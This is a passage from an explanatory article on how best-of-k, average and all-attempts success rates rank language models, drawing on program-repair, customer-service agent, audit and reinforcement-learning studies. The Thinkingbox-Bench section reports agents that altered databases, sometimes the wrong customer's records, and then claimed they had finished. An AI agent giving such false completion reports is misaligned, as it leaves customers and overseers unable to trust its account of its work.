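| Easy | 40 of 40 | 33 of 40 | 0.95 | 0.58 |
| Medium | 39 of 40 | 10 of 40 | 0.80 | 0.18 |
| Hard | 26 of 40 | 2 of 40 | 0.43 | 0.01 |

ChatGPT solved 65% of the older hard problems at least once, but fewer than half of its attempts at them succeeded. On the 2022 set it solved two hard problems, each in one of five attempts.

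The size of the drop between the two sets depends on the measure. On easy problems, TOP-5 fell by 17.5 percentage points and AVG-5 by 37. On hard problems, TOP-5 fell by 60 points and AVG-5 by 42. The measures differ because best-of-k success falls slowly while the success rate on a problem is high, and steeply as that rate nears zero. If the rate drops from 0.95 to 0.6, the chance of at least one success in five attempts is still 99%, but if it drops to near zero, all five attempts will probably fail.

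Tian and colleagues concluded that ChatGPT has trouble with problems it has not seen. The results fit that conclusion, and by either measure the drop in success on newer problems is far too large to be chance. The drop is weaker evidence that unfamiliarity is the cause, because LeetCode's newer problems may also be harder than older ones with the same difficulty label.

### Did a problem description make repairs worse?

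Tian and colleagues then repeated the repair experiment with one change. They added the assignment's description, which says what the program should do, above the faulty code. This helped Codex on both measures, raising its TOP-5 from 65.8% to 70.6% and its AVG-5 from 25.8% to 28.7%. For ChatGPT the two measures tell different stories. The table gives the changes in percentage points:

| Assignment | Change in TOP-5 | Change in AVG-5 |
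|---|---|---|
| Sequential search | −2.9 | −0.4 |
| Unique dates and months | +3.9 | +1.1 |
| Duplicate elimination | −3.0 | −0.7 |
| Sorting tuples | −11.2 | −0.3 |
| Top k elements | −0.9 | −2.3 |
| All programs | −2.8 | −0.2 |

The paper concluded that the description reduced ChatGPT's repair performance, because the model has a "limited attention span" and the description drew it away from the bug. That conclusion depends on TOP-5. With the description, the number of programs ChatGPT fixed at least once fell by about 50. But the number of correct patches fell by only about 16 out of 8,915 attempts, which is well within chance variation, so a single request would have worked about equally well either way.

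Sorting tuples accounts for most of the difference. Based on the percentages, ChatGPT produced about 923 correct patches for this assignment without the description and about 918 with it, but the number of programs with at least one correct patch fell from 281 to 241. The average number of correct patches per fixed program rose from 3.3 to 3.8. Chance alone would typically change the number of fixed programs by about 12 at most, so the loss of 40 is probably a real effect.

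For example, suppose a model fixes one program 20% of the time and another 60% of the time. Its average is 40%, and its expected TOP-5 is 83%. If a new prompt changes the rates to 0% and 80%, the average is still 40%, but the expected TOP-5 falls to 50%. The description seems to have had a similar effect, making repairs more dependable on some programs and rarer on others.

One possible explanation is that the description made ChatGPT's five answers to a program more alike. One student's sorting function lacked a break statement, so it repeated some elements in the result, a problem the description does not mention. When ChatGPT had to work out the function's purpose from the code alone, its attempts may have differed enough for one of them to remove the repeats. With the description, all five may have followed it and missed the same bug. But Tian and colleagues did not measure how similar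 the patches were, and the two success rates can diverge for other reasons.

Their evidence for limited attention came from reading programs that ChatGPT had fixed only without the description. Many of these had bugs that the description didn't cover. But some programs end up in this group by luck. If a program's success rate is 0.2 with either prompt, ChatGPT has a 22% chance of fixing it only without the description and the same chance of fixing it only with the description. Reading only the first group makes the description look worse than it was.

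They also took 35 programs that ChatGPT had failed to fix when given the description, and added to each request test cases that the program failed. ChatGPT then fixed 30 of them. That is far more than luck could explain after five failed attempts on each program, so the missing information clearly mattered. The result gives little support to the idea of limited attention, though, because the successful requests still contained the description and were even longer.

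For a programmer with good tests and time for five requests, leaving out the description was the better choice on four of the five assignments. Including it was better on the fifth, unique dates and months, partly because some students had submitted functions containing only a return statement, which gave ChatGPT very little information.

### TutorCode and the programs that models almost never fix

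*CREF*, which shares a lead author, Haoye Tian, with the ChatGPT study, tested 12 models on a harder collection called TutorCode. TutorCode contains 1,239 faulty C++ programs written by 427 students of a company that trains programmers. The programs are attempts at 35 problems in 12 tiers, from basic C++ to graph algorithms. The company had never published the programs, and the researchers released them only through a controlled interface to keep them out of training data. Every request included the problem description, and each model made five attempts at temperature 1.

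GPT-4 did best, with a TOP-5 of 66.5% and an AVG-5 of 52.0%. Six of the models fixed no more than 1.4% of the programs in five attempts. The table below lists the other six, along with the two models from the ChatGPT study. The last column shows the TOP-5 each model would have if all programs were equally hard, calculated as 1 − (1 − p)^5, where p is AVG-5. The gap between this figure and the observed TOP-5 shows how much the programs differ in difficulty.

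| Model | Collection | AVG-5 | Observed TOP-5 | TOP-5 if all programs were equally hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Python assignments | 60.1% | 84.0% | 99% |
| Codex | Python assignments | 25.8% | 65.8% | 78% |
| GPT-4 | TutorCode | 52.0% | 66.5% | 97% |
| GPT-3.5 | TutorCode | 41.5% | 56.8% | 93% |
| Claude Instant | TutorCode | 20.3% | 34.1% | 68% |
| Bard | TutorCode | 16.8% | 27.9% | 60% |
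| CodeLlama | TutorCode | 6.8% | 15.9% | 30% |
| StarChat | TutorCode | 5.7% | 11.7% | 25% |

If GPT-4 had a 52% chance on every program, it would fail all five attempts on only about 32 of the 1,239, but it failed all five on 415. If ChatGPT had the same chance on every Python program, it would leave about 18 unfixed, but it left 285. In both collections, there is a sizeable group of programs that the model almost never fixes, and it usually fixes the rest. GPT-4 succeeded in 78% of its attempts at programs it fixed at least once.

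Part of the 31-point gap comes from differences between tiers. GPT-4 had an AVG-5 of 94.6% in the lowest tier but fixed nothing in the highest, where the programs average more than 100 lines. Calculating the expected TOP-5 separately for each tier and then combining the results gives about 86%, so differences between tiers account for about 11 points. The other 20 points come from differences within tiers, where one student's mistake can be much harder to fix than another's.

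Five attempts per program are too few to distinguish programs that a model never fixes from those it fixes very rarely. Two patterns would reproduce ChatGPT's scores on the Python assignments. In one, ChatGPT never fixes about 16% of the programs and fixes each of the others on 71% of attempts. In the other, success rates range from 0 to 1, with many close to either end (a beta distribution with parameters 0.64 and 0.43). With 50 attempts per program, the first pattern would still give a best-of-k score of 84%, while the second would give about 96%. This difference matters to a user deciding whether to keep trying.

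*CREF* showed that giving the models more information can also help. Its repair procedure, also called CREF, starts with a human tutor's hint about the bug. If the patch fails the tests, the model receives an outline of the solution, and if the next patch also fails, it sees the failing tests. This raised GPT-4's AVG-5 from 52.0% to 76.6%. An attempt in this procedure can include three patches, so it isn't directly comparable to a single reply. However, TOP-5 can never be lower than AVG-5, so the procedure must have fixed at least 76.6% of the programs at least once. That is at least 10 percentage points more than GPT-4 fixed in five unaided attempts.

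Some of the seemingly impossible programs were also badly specified. GPT-4's AVG-5 in the fifth tier was only 16.9%, well below the tiers on either side, and the researchers found that both problems in that tier had ambiguous descriptions. Rewriting the descriptions raised GPT-4's AVG-5 under the full procedure from 47.0% to 76.7%.

Adding only the failing tests did not help much. GPT-4's AVG-5 fell slightly, from 52.0% to 49.7%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 41.5% to 42.2%. Tian and colleagues saw far more improvement, with 30 repairs in 35, but they had selected programs that ChatGPT could not fix, and TutorCode's failing tests made the requests very long. *CREF* reported only AVG-5 for these comparisons. Given the sorting results, the tests might have changed which programs GPT-4 could fix without changing its average much, and AVG-5 alone would not show this.

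Neither score shows whether a model repaired the student's program or largely rewrote it. *CREF* compared the size of each successful patch with that of the human correction, and GPT-4's patches were about 3.7 times as large. A tutor who wants a student to see one small mistake may find such a patch unhelpful even though it passes every test.

### Repair results from 2026

Models have improved enormously since these studies. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Towards the Generalizability of Leveraging ChatGPT in APR via Self-enhancing*, gave GPT-3.5 Turbo and the much newer GPT-5.4-mini the same bugs. The results for a plain request were:

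| Collection | Bugs | Fixed by GPT-3.5 Turbo | Fixed by GPT-5.4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defects4J (Java) | 835 | 53 | 358 |
| HumanEval-Java | 163 | 97 | 160 |
| BugsInPy, type errors (Python) | 54 | 7 | 36 |

Each model made only one attempt per bug, but differences this large still show which model is better. The study's smaller differences are less reliable. On the 54 Python bugs, GPT-3.5 Turbo fixed seven with a plain request, and five, six and nine with three methods that added extra steps. A second run could easily rank the four approaches differently.

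Mastora and Sullivan (2026), in *An Executable Benchmark for LLM-Based HLS Repair*, reported both measures for newer models on 125 bugs in C programs that other software converts into circuit designs. Each model made five independent attempts per bug at temperature 1. They called the scores pass@1 and pass@5, which are the same as AVG-5 and TOP-5 when there are exactly five attempts. They also counted the distinct patches among the five.

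| Model | AVG-5 | TOP-5 | AVG-5 / TOP-5 | Different patches, as a share of five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 42.4% | 63.2% | 0.67 | 0.970 |
| GPT-4o | 53.3% | 70.4% | 0.76 | 0.954 |
| GPT-5.4 | 73.4% | 78.4% | 0.94 | 0.771 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 75.7% | 78.4% | 0.97 | 0.310 |

Between the weakest model and the strongest, AVG-5 rises by 33 points and TOP-5 by only 15. The newer models can fix more of the bugs, but they improved more in consistency, and now fix them almost every time. For Claude Opus 4.6, four more attempts after the first add less than three percentage points to its success rate. It never fixed 27 of the bugs, and 20 of these were in CHStone, a group of programs with very large source files.

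GPT-5.4 produced nearly four different patches per bug and Claude Opus 4.6 about one and a half, yet each fixed 98 of the 125 bugs. Part of the reason may be that Mastora and Sullivan counted two patches as different if any character other than a space or line break differed. Five versions of the same fix with different comments would therefore count as five patches.

Even real variety helps only if the model sometimes produces a correct patch. GPT-4o never fixed any of the three bugs involving buffer indexing, although about four in five of its patches for them were different. Repeated attempts helped more with bugs in which a program shifts bits by the wrong amount. Making five attempts instead of one raised the success rate on these by 15 to 37 percentage points, depending on the model, because the models occasionally produced the right amount. There were only eight such bugs, so the size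 of the gain is uncertain.

On larger software projects, the two measures can favour different models. The leaderboard SWE-rebench (2026) gives agents five attempts at each of a set of recent issues from GitHub projects. On 57 issues from February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest average success rate at 65.3%, ahead of Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview at 62.3%, but Gemini resolved 43 issues at least once and Claude 40. A difference of three issues is too small to establish that Gemini can solve a wider range. The contrast is clearer between Qwen3-Coder-Next and a small Devstral model, which each resolved 36 issues at least once but averaged 54.4% and 38.9% respectively.

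SWE-rebench warns that reporting only the highest-scoring of several runs can overstate what a model can do. That run's score is at least as high as the average across the runs. It can't be higher than the best-of-k score, TOP-k, because every task the run solves also counts towards TOP-k. A reader who sees only the best run's score can't tell how close it is to either measure.

Some repair studies still rely on best-of-k success alone. *HEJ-Robust* (2026) tests whether repair models still work when the faulty Java code is written differently, and uses Pass@10 as the main measure for all its conclusions about robustness. With exactly ten patches per bug, Pass@10 is the same as TOP-10. A fall in TOP-10 shows that something has changed, but a model whose success rate on a bug dropped from 0.9 to 0.5 would still have a 99.9% chance of at least one success in ten independent attempts.

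All these scores depend on correctly recorded test results. In one archive of repair experiments, *Decided or Open?* (2026) found 1,871 patches that were copies of the developers' own fixes for Defects4J bugs, of which 201 were recorded as failures. About a third of GPT-4's copies were recorded as failures, mostly compilation failures. Each wrongly recorded failure lowers AVG-k, but it lowers TOP-k only if no other attempt at the same bug has a recorded success.

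### Writing and revising finite-element code

The pattern also appears in programming harder than repair. Engineers use finite-element analysis to calculate things like how a plate bends under a load, by dividing the plate into small pieces and solving equations for all of them together. In *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models*, Hamdi, Shor and Lejeune (2026) gave 15 models 17 tasks of this kind. An attempt succeeded if the program's results matched those of a reference program on a fixed set of inputs.

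Each model made five attempts at every task, writing the code in one go without running it. Six of the models also worked as agents that could run their code, test it and revise it before submitting. Hamdi and colleagues used the five attempts to estimate the probability that at least one of three attempts succeeds (pass@3) and the probability that all three succeed (pass^3).

Claude Opus 5 had the highest pass@3 of the six agents, using a simple set of tools called SimpleAgent. Its successes were distributed as follows:

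| Successes in five attempts | Number of tasks |
|---|---|
| 5 | 13 |
| 4 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 |

The model solved every task at least once, so its TOP-5 was 100%. Its average success was 85.9%, its pass@3 was 96.5% and its pass^3 was 77.1%. All four figures come from the same 85 attempts. An engineer who could reliably recognise a correct program would have one for every task, but relying on a single submission would give a wrong program about one time in seven, usually on one of the same four tasks.

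The task that Claude Opus 5 solved only once was a simulation of a vibrating elastic bar. GPT-5.6 Sol solved it on all five attempts, even without running its code, although its average across all tasks was lower. A low success rate therefore reflects the model as much as the task.

Among models that wrote their code in one go, the top model depended on the measure. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest average, 87.1%, compared with 82.4% for Gemini 4 Argon. But Gemini led in pass@3, with 95.9% to Claude's 93.5%, because it solved all 17 tasks at least once and Claude failed one of them every time. Since Gemini's lead depends on a single task, the result is stronger evidence that the two measures can rank models differently than that either model is better.

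GPT-5.6 Luna's results were nearly the reverse of those in the experiment with problem descriptions. Working as an agent with SimpleAgent, it succeeded in 49 of 85 attempts, compared with 46 when it wrote its code in one go. These successes covered 15 tasks instead of 13, so pass@3 rose from 70.6% to 80.6%, but pass^3 fell slightly, from 38.8% to 38.2%. Being able to run and revise its code let the model occasionally solve tasks it had always failed, but did not make it more dependable overall.

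Agents often submitted wrong programs after running their own tests. Hamdi and colleagues used language models to classify 249 such failures. The tests left out relevant cases in 73% of them and contained the same error as the program in 28.5%. In response, the researchers split the work between two models. GPT-6 Astra wrote the code, and Claude Fable 5.1 wrote tests from the task's specification without seeing the source code. Only the tester could approve a submission.

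This arrangement raised average success to 92.9%, pass@3 to 97.6% and pass^3 to 88.8%. When each model worked alone without running its code, pass^3 was 68.8% for Astra and 79.4% for Fable. The improvement is large, but the comparison does not isolate the effect of adding a second model, because Hamdi and colleagues did not test either model alone as an agent. They also designed the arrangement after studying failures on the same 17 tasks, so a new set of tasks would be a fairer test.

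## Success on every attempt

A programmer with good tests can ask for five patches and keep one that passes, but a company whose agent changes hotel bookings can't choose among attempts this way, because the first attempt already changes the booking. For such work, *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) introduced pass^k, or "pass hat k", the probability that all k independent attempts at a task succeed, averaged over the tasks. The benchmark simulates customer service, with a language model playing the customer. Every attempt at a task starts from the same instructions and database, but the wording of both the agent and the customer varies.

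For a task with success rate p, pass^k is simply p^k. To estimate it from n attempts with c successes, choose k of the attempts at random without repeats. The share of choices that contain only successes is

C(c, k) / C(n, k)

which is 0 when there are fewer than k successes. This estimate is unbiased for the same reason as the one for pass@k. For the four invented programs from earlier, which the model fixed in five, three, one and none of five attempts, it gives:

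| k | A | B | C | D | pass^k | pass@k |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 0.325 | 0.575 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0.275 | 0.65 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.70 |
| 5 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.75 |

At k = 1, best-of-k success and pass^k both equal average success. As k grows, pass^k falls toward the share of programs that the model fixes every time. At k = 2, the two measures are equally far from the average. If the model fixes a program with probability p on each attempt, a second attempt raises the chance of at least one success by p(1 − p) and lowers the chance that every attempt succeeds by the same amount.

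Pass^k also distinguishes the two ways, described earlier, that a model can average 0.6. A model that succeeds 60% of the time on every task has a TOP-5 of 0.99 and a pass^5 of 0.08. A model that always solves the same 60% of tasks and never solves the rest scores 0.6 on both measures.

Each model would make about 400 mistakes in 1,000 requests, so the average is enough for someone who only wants to know how many mistakes to expect. Pass^k shows whether the mistakes are concentrated on certain tasks. If they are, a company can learn which requests to pass to its staff and stop checking the others. If they are spread evenly, someone has to check every answer, although retrying a failed request will usually help.

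As with pass@k, applying the formula to the average success rate gives the wrong answer unless all tasks are equally hard. *Beyond pass@1* (Khanal, Tao and Zhou, 2026) quotes τ-bench results in which GPT-4o averaged 61% success on retail tasks and succeeded on all eight attempts for 25% of them. If every task had a 61% success rate, the 25% would be only 2%. GPT-4o must therefore have succeeded almost every time on a sizeable group of tasks. The paper labels the 25% "pass@8", but it must be pass^8, because pass@8 is never lower than the average.

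*SEATauBench* (2026), which adapts this kind of test to Southeast Asian languages, divides pass^3 by average success. The ratio is the chance that, after a successful attempt picked at random, two more attempts at the same task will also succeed. It is 0.275 / 0.45, or 0.61, for the four programs and 1 for a model whose results never vary.

### Two models with nearly the same average

*One Success Isn't Reliability*, published in August 2026, presents a larger test of this kind called Thinkingbox-Bench. The test has 507 tasks from online retail, travel, car insurance, IT support at a bank, and IT and staff support at a consulting firm. In one task, a customer asks to upgrade a shop membership. The simulated customer gives a name and email address only if the agent asks for them, and the agent has to follow the shop's policies and update the right records.

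A program then compares the final database with the correct one. A missing, wrong or extra change makes the whole attempt a failure, and 30 of the tasks also have requirements for the agent's final message. Each model made 20 attempts at every task. The table shows five of the 18 models:

| Model | Average success | Tasks never solved | Tasks solved sometimes | Tasks solved all 20 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
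| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 106 | 160 | 241 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.4% | 45 | 334 | 128 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 147 | 129 | 231 |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 31 | 408 | 68 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 32.1% | 222 | 215 | 70 |

GPT-6 Astra and Kimi-K3 come close to the two imaginary models. Their average success rates differ by less than a percentage point, but Astra gives the same result every time on about three quarters of the tasks, while Kimi's results vary on four fifths of them. Kimi has the highest pass@20 of all the models, 93.89%, but a reported pass^20 of only 17.60%. Astra is fifth on average success and second on pass^20. Claude Opus 4.6 has a much lower average success rate than Kimi but solves slightly more tasks on every attempt.

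A real business would find it hard to benefit from Kimi's high pass@20. In 81% of failed attempts across 12 of the models, the agent changed something in the database and then reported that it had finished. A customer would often have no sign that anything was wrong. A second attempt would also start from the altered records, whereas the benchmark restores a fresh copy each time.

Some of the failures may not be caused by the agent, because the researchers count technical errors, such as a failed connection to the model, as failed attempts. This hardly affects pass@20, but if 1% of attempts failed for such reasons, an agent that otherwise always succeeded would have a pass^20 of only 82%.

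The simulated customer can also make mistakes. Two language models checked 19,390 of its replies and flagged 6.3% for contradicting the available information or adding an important unsupported detail. Human reviewers agreed with only about half of the flags they examined. But an invented detail in one of 20 conversations could be enough to remove a task from the last column.

### Why the reported figures run high

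With exactly 20 attempts per task, the unbiased estimate of pass^20 is the share of tasks solved all 20 times. GPT-5.2 solved 44 of the 507 tasks every time, or 8.7%, but its reported pass^20 is 11.75%. The reported figure is higher because the researchers used a plug-in estimate, (c/n)^k, where c is the number of successes in n attempts. This estimate gives partial credit for tasks the model solved on only some attempts. A task solved 19 times out of 20 adds 0.95^20, or 0.36, to the total instead of 0.

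The plug-in estimate is too high on average. For a task with a true success rate of 0.9, pass^20 is 0.12, but the plug-in estimate averages 0.26. The bias is opposite to that of the plug-in estimate for pass@k because, as Milletarì and Kundu explain, p^k curves upwards as p rises.

The researchers chose the plug-in estimate knowing that it was biased. They argue that the unbiased estimate is zero for any task with fewer than 20 successes, so it does little to separate models on difficult tasks. But the plug-in estimate hardly helps either, because a task with ten successes adds only about one millionth. Nearly all of its increase over the unbiased estimate comes from tasks that the model solved 17 to 19 times. A smaller k would work better. The same 20 attempts give an unbiased estimate of pass^5, to which a task with ten successes adds 0.016.

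The choice of estimate affects some comparisons. Kimi-K3's reported pass^20 is two points higher than Claude Opus 4.6's, but Opus 4.6 solved 70 tasks on every attempt and Kimi-K3 solved 68. Claude Opus 5's reported 47.53% matches 241 of 507 tasks, so it appears to be a strict count, unlike the other models' figures. GPT-6 Astra's reported figure is 46.89%, but its strict count is 231 tasks, or 45.6%. Opus 5 therefore leads Astra by ten tasks, rather than the three or so calculated from the reported percentages. That lead is about two points, which is still smaller than the uncertainty of about four points either way.

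### Consistency in audit work

*FinancialAuditBench* (Huang, Babu and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on another kind of office work, auditing. An auditor checks whether a company's accounts match the evidence, for example by tracing a recorded sale to an order, an invoice and a shipping record, and documents the checks in a spreadsheet called a workpaper. The researchers created files for six imaginary companies and gave each of eleven models eight attempts at each of 45 workpapers. A workpaper passed only if it met every applicable requirement, about ten on average, from a list drawn up with auditors.

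| Model | Average success | pass^2 | pass^4 | pass^8 | pass@8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.69 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.87 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.66 | 0.56 | 0.44 | 0.31 | 0.82 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.44 | 0.29 | 0.18 | 0.13 | 0.76 |
| GLM-5.2 | 0.29 | 0.21 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.58 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.29 | 0.17 | 0.07 | 0.00 | 0.58 |

GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 have the same average and the same pass@8, so dividing the average by pass@8, as with AVG-k and TOP-k earlier, gives 0.5 for both. Only their pass^8 scores differ. Each model completed 26 workpapers at least once, but GLM completed seven of these on all eight attempts, while Kimi completed none on all eight.

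The difference between GLM and Kimi may depend on a few easy tasks. One type of workpaper checks whether a company's list of journal entries is complete. The models passed it in 95% of attempts, compared with 4% for workpapers on money that customers owe. GLM met 99.6% of the requirements on the journal-entry workpapers, and Kimi met 93.2%. Occasional slips by Kimi on these workpapers could therefore account for much of the gap. Such slips would still be a weakness, but they would not show that GLM is more dependable on the harder workpapers.

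Huang and colleagues reran the few attempts that failed because of technical errors, so those errors do not lower pass^8 here. Grading mistakes could still lower it, since a language model judged some of the requirements. If the grading wrongly rejected 2% of correct workpapers, a perfect agent's pass^8 would fall to 0.85.

The researchers conclude that professionals still need to review the agents' work. Average success alone supports this, since even the best model failed 31% of the time. An auditor who asks for a workpaper once should expect that failure rate, not the 56% suggested by a pass^8 of 0.44. Pass^8 matters to a firm deciding which workpapers it could one day stop checking. For Claude Opus 5.5, at most 20 of the 45 workpapers would be candidates.

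Consistency also depends on the type of work. GPT-6 Astra was among the most consistent models on Thinkingbox-Bench, where it solved 46% of tasks on all 20 attempts, but it completed only 13% of the audit workpapers on all eight attempts. Both tests used the model's medium reasoning setting, so the gap isn't due to different reasoning settings. Kimi K3 varied a great deal on both benchmarks.

Task length may also affect how consistently a model succeeds. Khanal and colleagues ran ten open models three times on 396 tasks that would take a person from a few minutes to more than two hours. In software engineering, the average share of each task completed fell from 0.90 on the shortest tasks to 0.44 on the longest. In document processing it barely changed, from 0.74 to 0.71. They describe the fall as a decline in reliability, but a lower average does not show whether results vary more between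 attempts. A model that completed the same half of a long task every time would score 0.5 with no variation at all.

### What a stronger model gains

Finding the cause of a failure in a large online service shows more clearly how consistency improves. Such a service consists of many small programs that call one another, and the program that reports an error is often not the one at fault. In one case, a shopping-cart program logged hundreds of refused connections. The cause was an inventory program that had stopped receiving requests but logged no errors.

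Bi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Free to Look, Free to Reason*, collected 90 cases from public datasets and ran two models of different strength three times each. Both models worked in two kinds of agent, one that searched the data with database queries and one that wrote its own analysis programs. They counted an attempt as correct if the first component the model named was a true cause.

The agents were right 69% of the time on average with the weaker model, GPT-6 Luna, and 84% to 87% of the time with the stronger one, GPT-6.1 Sol. Very little of this gain came from newly solvable cases, since the share solved at least once rose by only two to seven percentage points. The share solved on some attempts but not others fell from 32–36% to 7–8%, so the share solved all three times rose by more than 25 points. Mastora and Sullivan's repair results, described earlier, showed the same pattern.

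Luna, the weaker model, failed every attempt on 26% of the cases when it received a prepared summary of the data and had to answer at once. When it could investigate the data on its own, that share fell to 14–16%, but its answers varied about as much as before. In this experiment, better access to the data mainly increased the number of cases the model could solve at least once, while switching to a better model mainly made the answers more consistent.

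Three attempts are not many for measuring consistency. A case with a success rate of 0.9 will succeed on all three attempts 73% of the time and look completely dependable. But this applies to both models, and it is unlikely to explain such a large drop in mixed results.

### Does reinforcement learning add new solutions?

In reinforcement learning, a model makes several attempts at a training task and a program scores them. Training then makes the successful attempts more likely and the failed ones less likely. A common version compares each attempt with the others in a group of eight. If all eight fail, their scores are the same, so the model learns nothing from them.

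This training raises average success, and researchers compare pass@k before and after it to test whether the model learns to solve new problems or only solves familiar ones more often. If training only makes existing solutions more frequent, the trained model should lead at k = 1 and the original (base) model should catch up as k grows. If training adds new solutions, the trained model should stay ahead.

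Yue et al. (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, argued that reinforcement learning mostly makes existing solutions more frequent. The base models could already produce the reasoning that the trained models used, and the range of solvable problems often narrowed as training continued. Six popular training algorithms gave similar results. Distillation, in which a model learns from the output of a stronger one, did add new ways of reasoning.

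Milletarì and Kundu's results from November 2026 largely agree. They compared Qwen-3.8-27b before and after reinforcement learning on the Thinkingbox tasks. Average success rose from 51.7% to 60.8%. The difference in pass@k was no longer statistically significant at k = 5 and had almost disappeared at k = 20, but the estimates of pass^k were higher after training.

The improvement was uneven, with the observed success rate rising on 291 tasks, falling on 126 and staying the same on 90. Many of these changes are small enough to be due to chance, but the researchers found 164 that probably are not. A model can therefore become less dependable on some tasks even when its average success rate rises.

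The choice of training tasks may also have limited what the model could learn. According to *One Success Isn't Reliability*, the researchers estimated the base model's success rate on each candidate task and excluded those where it was probably below 8%. The model therefore had little practice with problems it almost never solved. Excluding these tasks makes sense for efficient training, but it also makes new solutions less likely to appear.

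Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, reached the opposite conclusion for agents. They trained a small Qwen model to answer questions by searching a collection of paragraphs. Some questions required two searches in sequence, such as finding the director of a film and then the director's nationality. Others required comparing two things that the model could look up separately. They also tested the model on mathematics problems that were not part of the training.

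Their measure, PASS@(k,T), is the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds when the agent can search at most T times in each. Varying T as well as k matters because more attempts cannot replace a missing step. An agent limited to one search cannot look up the nationality of a director it has not yet identified, unless it already knows the answer or guesses it. With 64 attempts and up to five searches in each, the results were:

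| Type of question (100 each) | Solved by base model | Solved after training | Gained | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, no search | 84 | 84 | 3 | 3 |
| Comparisons | 82 | 86 | 5 | 1 |
| Two searches in sequence | 77 | 81 | 5 | 1 |

With one attempt, the base model solved 36.3% of the two-step questions and the trained model solved 33.5%. The trained model overtook the base model at about four attempts and led by four percentage points at 64. If training had only made existing solutions more frequent, the trained model should have led at one attempt and lost that lead with more attempts. Zhai and colleagues conclude that training extended what the agent could do.

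The numbers are too small for such a firm conclusion. If training had no effect, a split as uneven as five to one would occur about 22% of the time. Combining both kinds of search question gives ten gained and two lost, which is more convincing because a split that uneven would occur by chance about 4% of the time. The paper describes the expansion as small for comparisons and substantial for two-step questions, but each kind gained five questions and lost one.

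The contrast was larger with a model that learned by imitating 200 worked examples. It solved only 73 of the two-step questions. In 64 attempts, it produced an average of about 15 distinct sequences of searches, compared with 40 for the base model and 46 for the model trained with reinforcement learning. Greater variety alone could therefore explain some of the reinforcement learning model's lead at large k.

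Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a new solution. Zhai and colleagues define a model's capability as the problems it could solve with unlimited attempts. But softmax gives every token a probability above zero, so a model whose decoder doesn't discard unlikely tokens has some chance of producing any answer short enough for it to write. By this definition, training could never add to such a model's capability.

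In practice, we have to decide how rare a solution must be before we treat it as missing. If training raises a task's success rate from 0.5% to 5%, the chance of solving it at least once in 64 attempts rises from 27% to 96%. The task would often look newly solvable in such a test, although training had only made a rare solution more common. Zhai and colleagues explain their result this way, having found that training shifted the model towards strategies it already had.

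The two sides therefore agree about the mechanism more than their conclusions suggest. The evidence better supports the finding that reinforcement learning can make a model much more consistent without greatly widening the range of tasks it solves. But the Thinkingbox and search experiments each used 200 training tasks or fewer, so they are weak evidence about much longer training.

### Rare harmful acts

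In a safety test, the event that researchers count may be a harmful act, such as deleting files the user wanted to keep. The formula for at least one success then gives the probability of at least one harmful act in k attempts:

| Chance per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.6% | 63% | more than 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% |

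A failure rate that looks negligible for one attempt can therefore matter a lot in a widely used system. If a model did something harmful in one conversation in a million, a service with a million conversations a day would have a 63% chance of at least one harmful conversation each day.

The table also shows how easily a test can miss a rare problem. A model with a 1% chance of acting harmfully on each attempt has a 37% chance of completing 100 attempts without doing so. That 37% is the model's pass^100 if we count an attempt as successful when nothing harmful happens.

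As with ordinary tasks, an average may not show where the failures are. Suppose a safety test has 100 different requests and an average harmful rate of 1%. If the rate is 1% for every request, about 63 of the requests will produce at least one harmful act when each is attempted 100 times. If one request always causes harm and the others never do, only that request will. A developer who tried each request once would see about one harmful act in either case, and could not tell whether the problem was general or confined to one kind of request.

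Harmful acts also need to be counted separately from ordinary failures. In the Thinkingbox experiments, 12 models made 121,680 attempts, and 28% of these left an extra, unintended change in the database, such as a duplicate support ticket or a change to the wrong customer's account. Average success and pass^k count both as failures, just like a task the agent did not finish. A company deciding whether to let an agent work unsupervised would need a separate rate for the changes that could do serious damage.

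## Who picks the correct answer out of k

ChatGPT's TOP-5 of 84% on the student programs doesn't mean that a student who received its five patches would have ended up with a working program that often. The case for treating best-of-k success as a measure of practical value rests on three premises:

- A correct answer appears among the k attempts.
- Someone or something can recognise it.
- Checking the answers costs less than a correct one is worth.

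TOP-k measures only whether a correct answer appears among the k answers, and how well it does so depends on the quality of the tests. Tian and colleagues recognized that someone still has to pick out the correct answer. They advised programmers to request several suggestions, but added that only developers who can assess the output should use the model.

### Whether a correct answer appears

As in the repair collections, differences in difficulty between problems limit how much extra attempts help. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) gives an example with 128 problems from MATH, a benchmark of competition mathematics. Llama-3-8B-Instruct solves them 27% of the time on average. If they were all equally hard, its success rate within ten attempts would be 96%. The actual rate is 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the problems.

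Models tend to fail on the same problems, so adding attempts from a second model helps less than it would if their failures were independent. Mixing in attempts from Gemma-7B raised success by 1.6 percentage points, whereas independent failures would have given 5 points. Software agents also share failures. On SWE-bench Verified, 175 submitted agents all failed to resolve the same 26 of the 500 issues.

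### What the developer surveys asked

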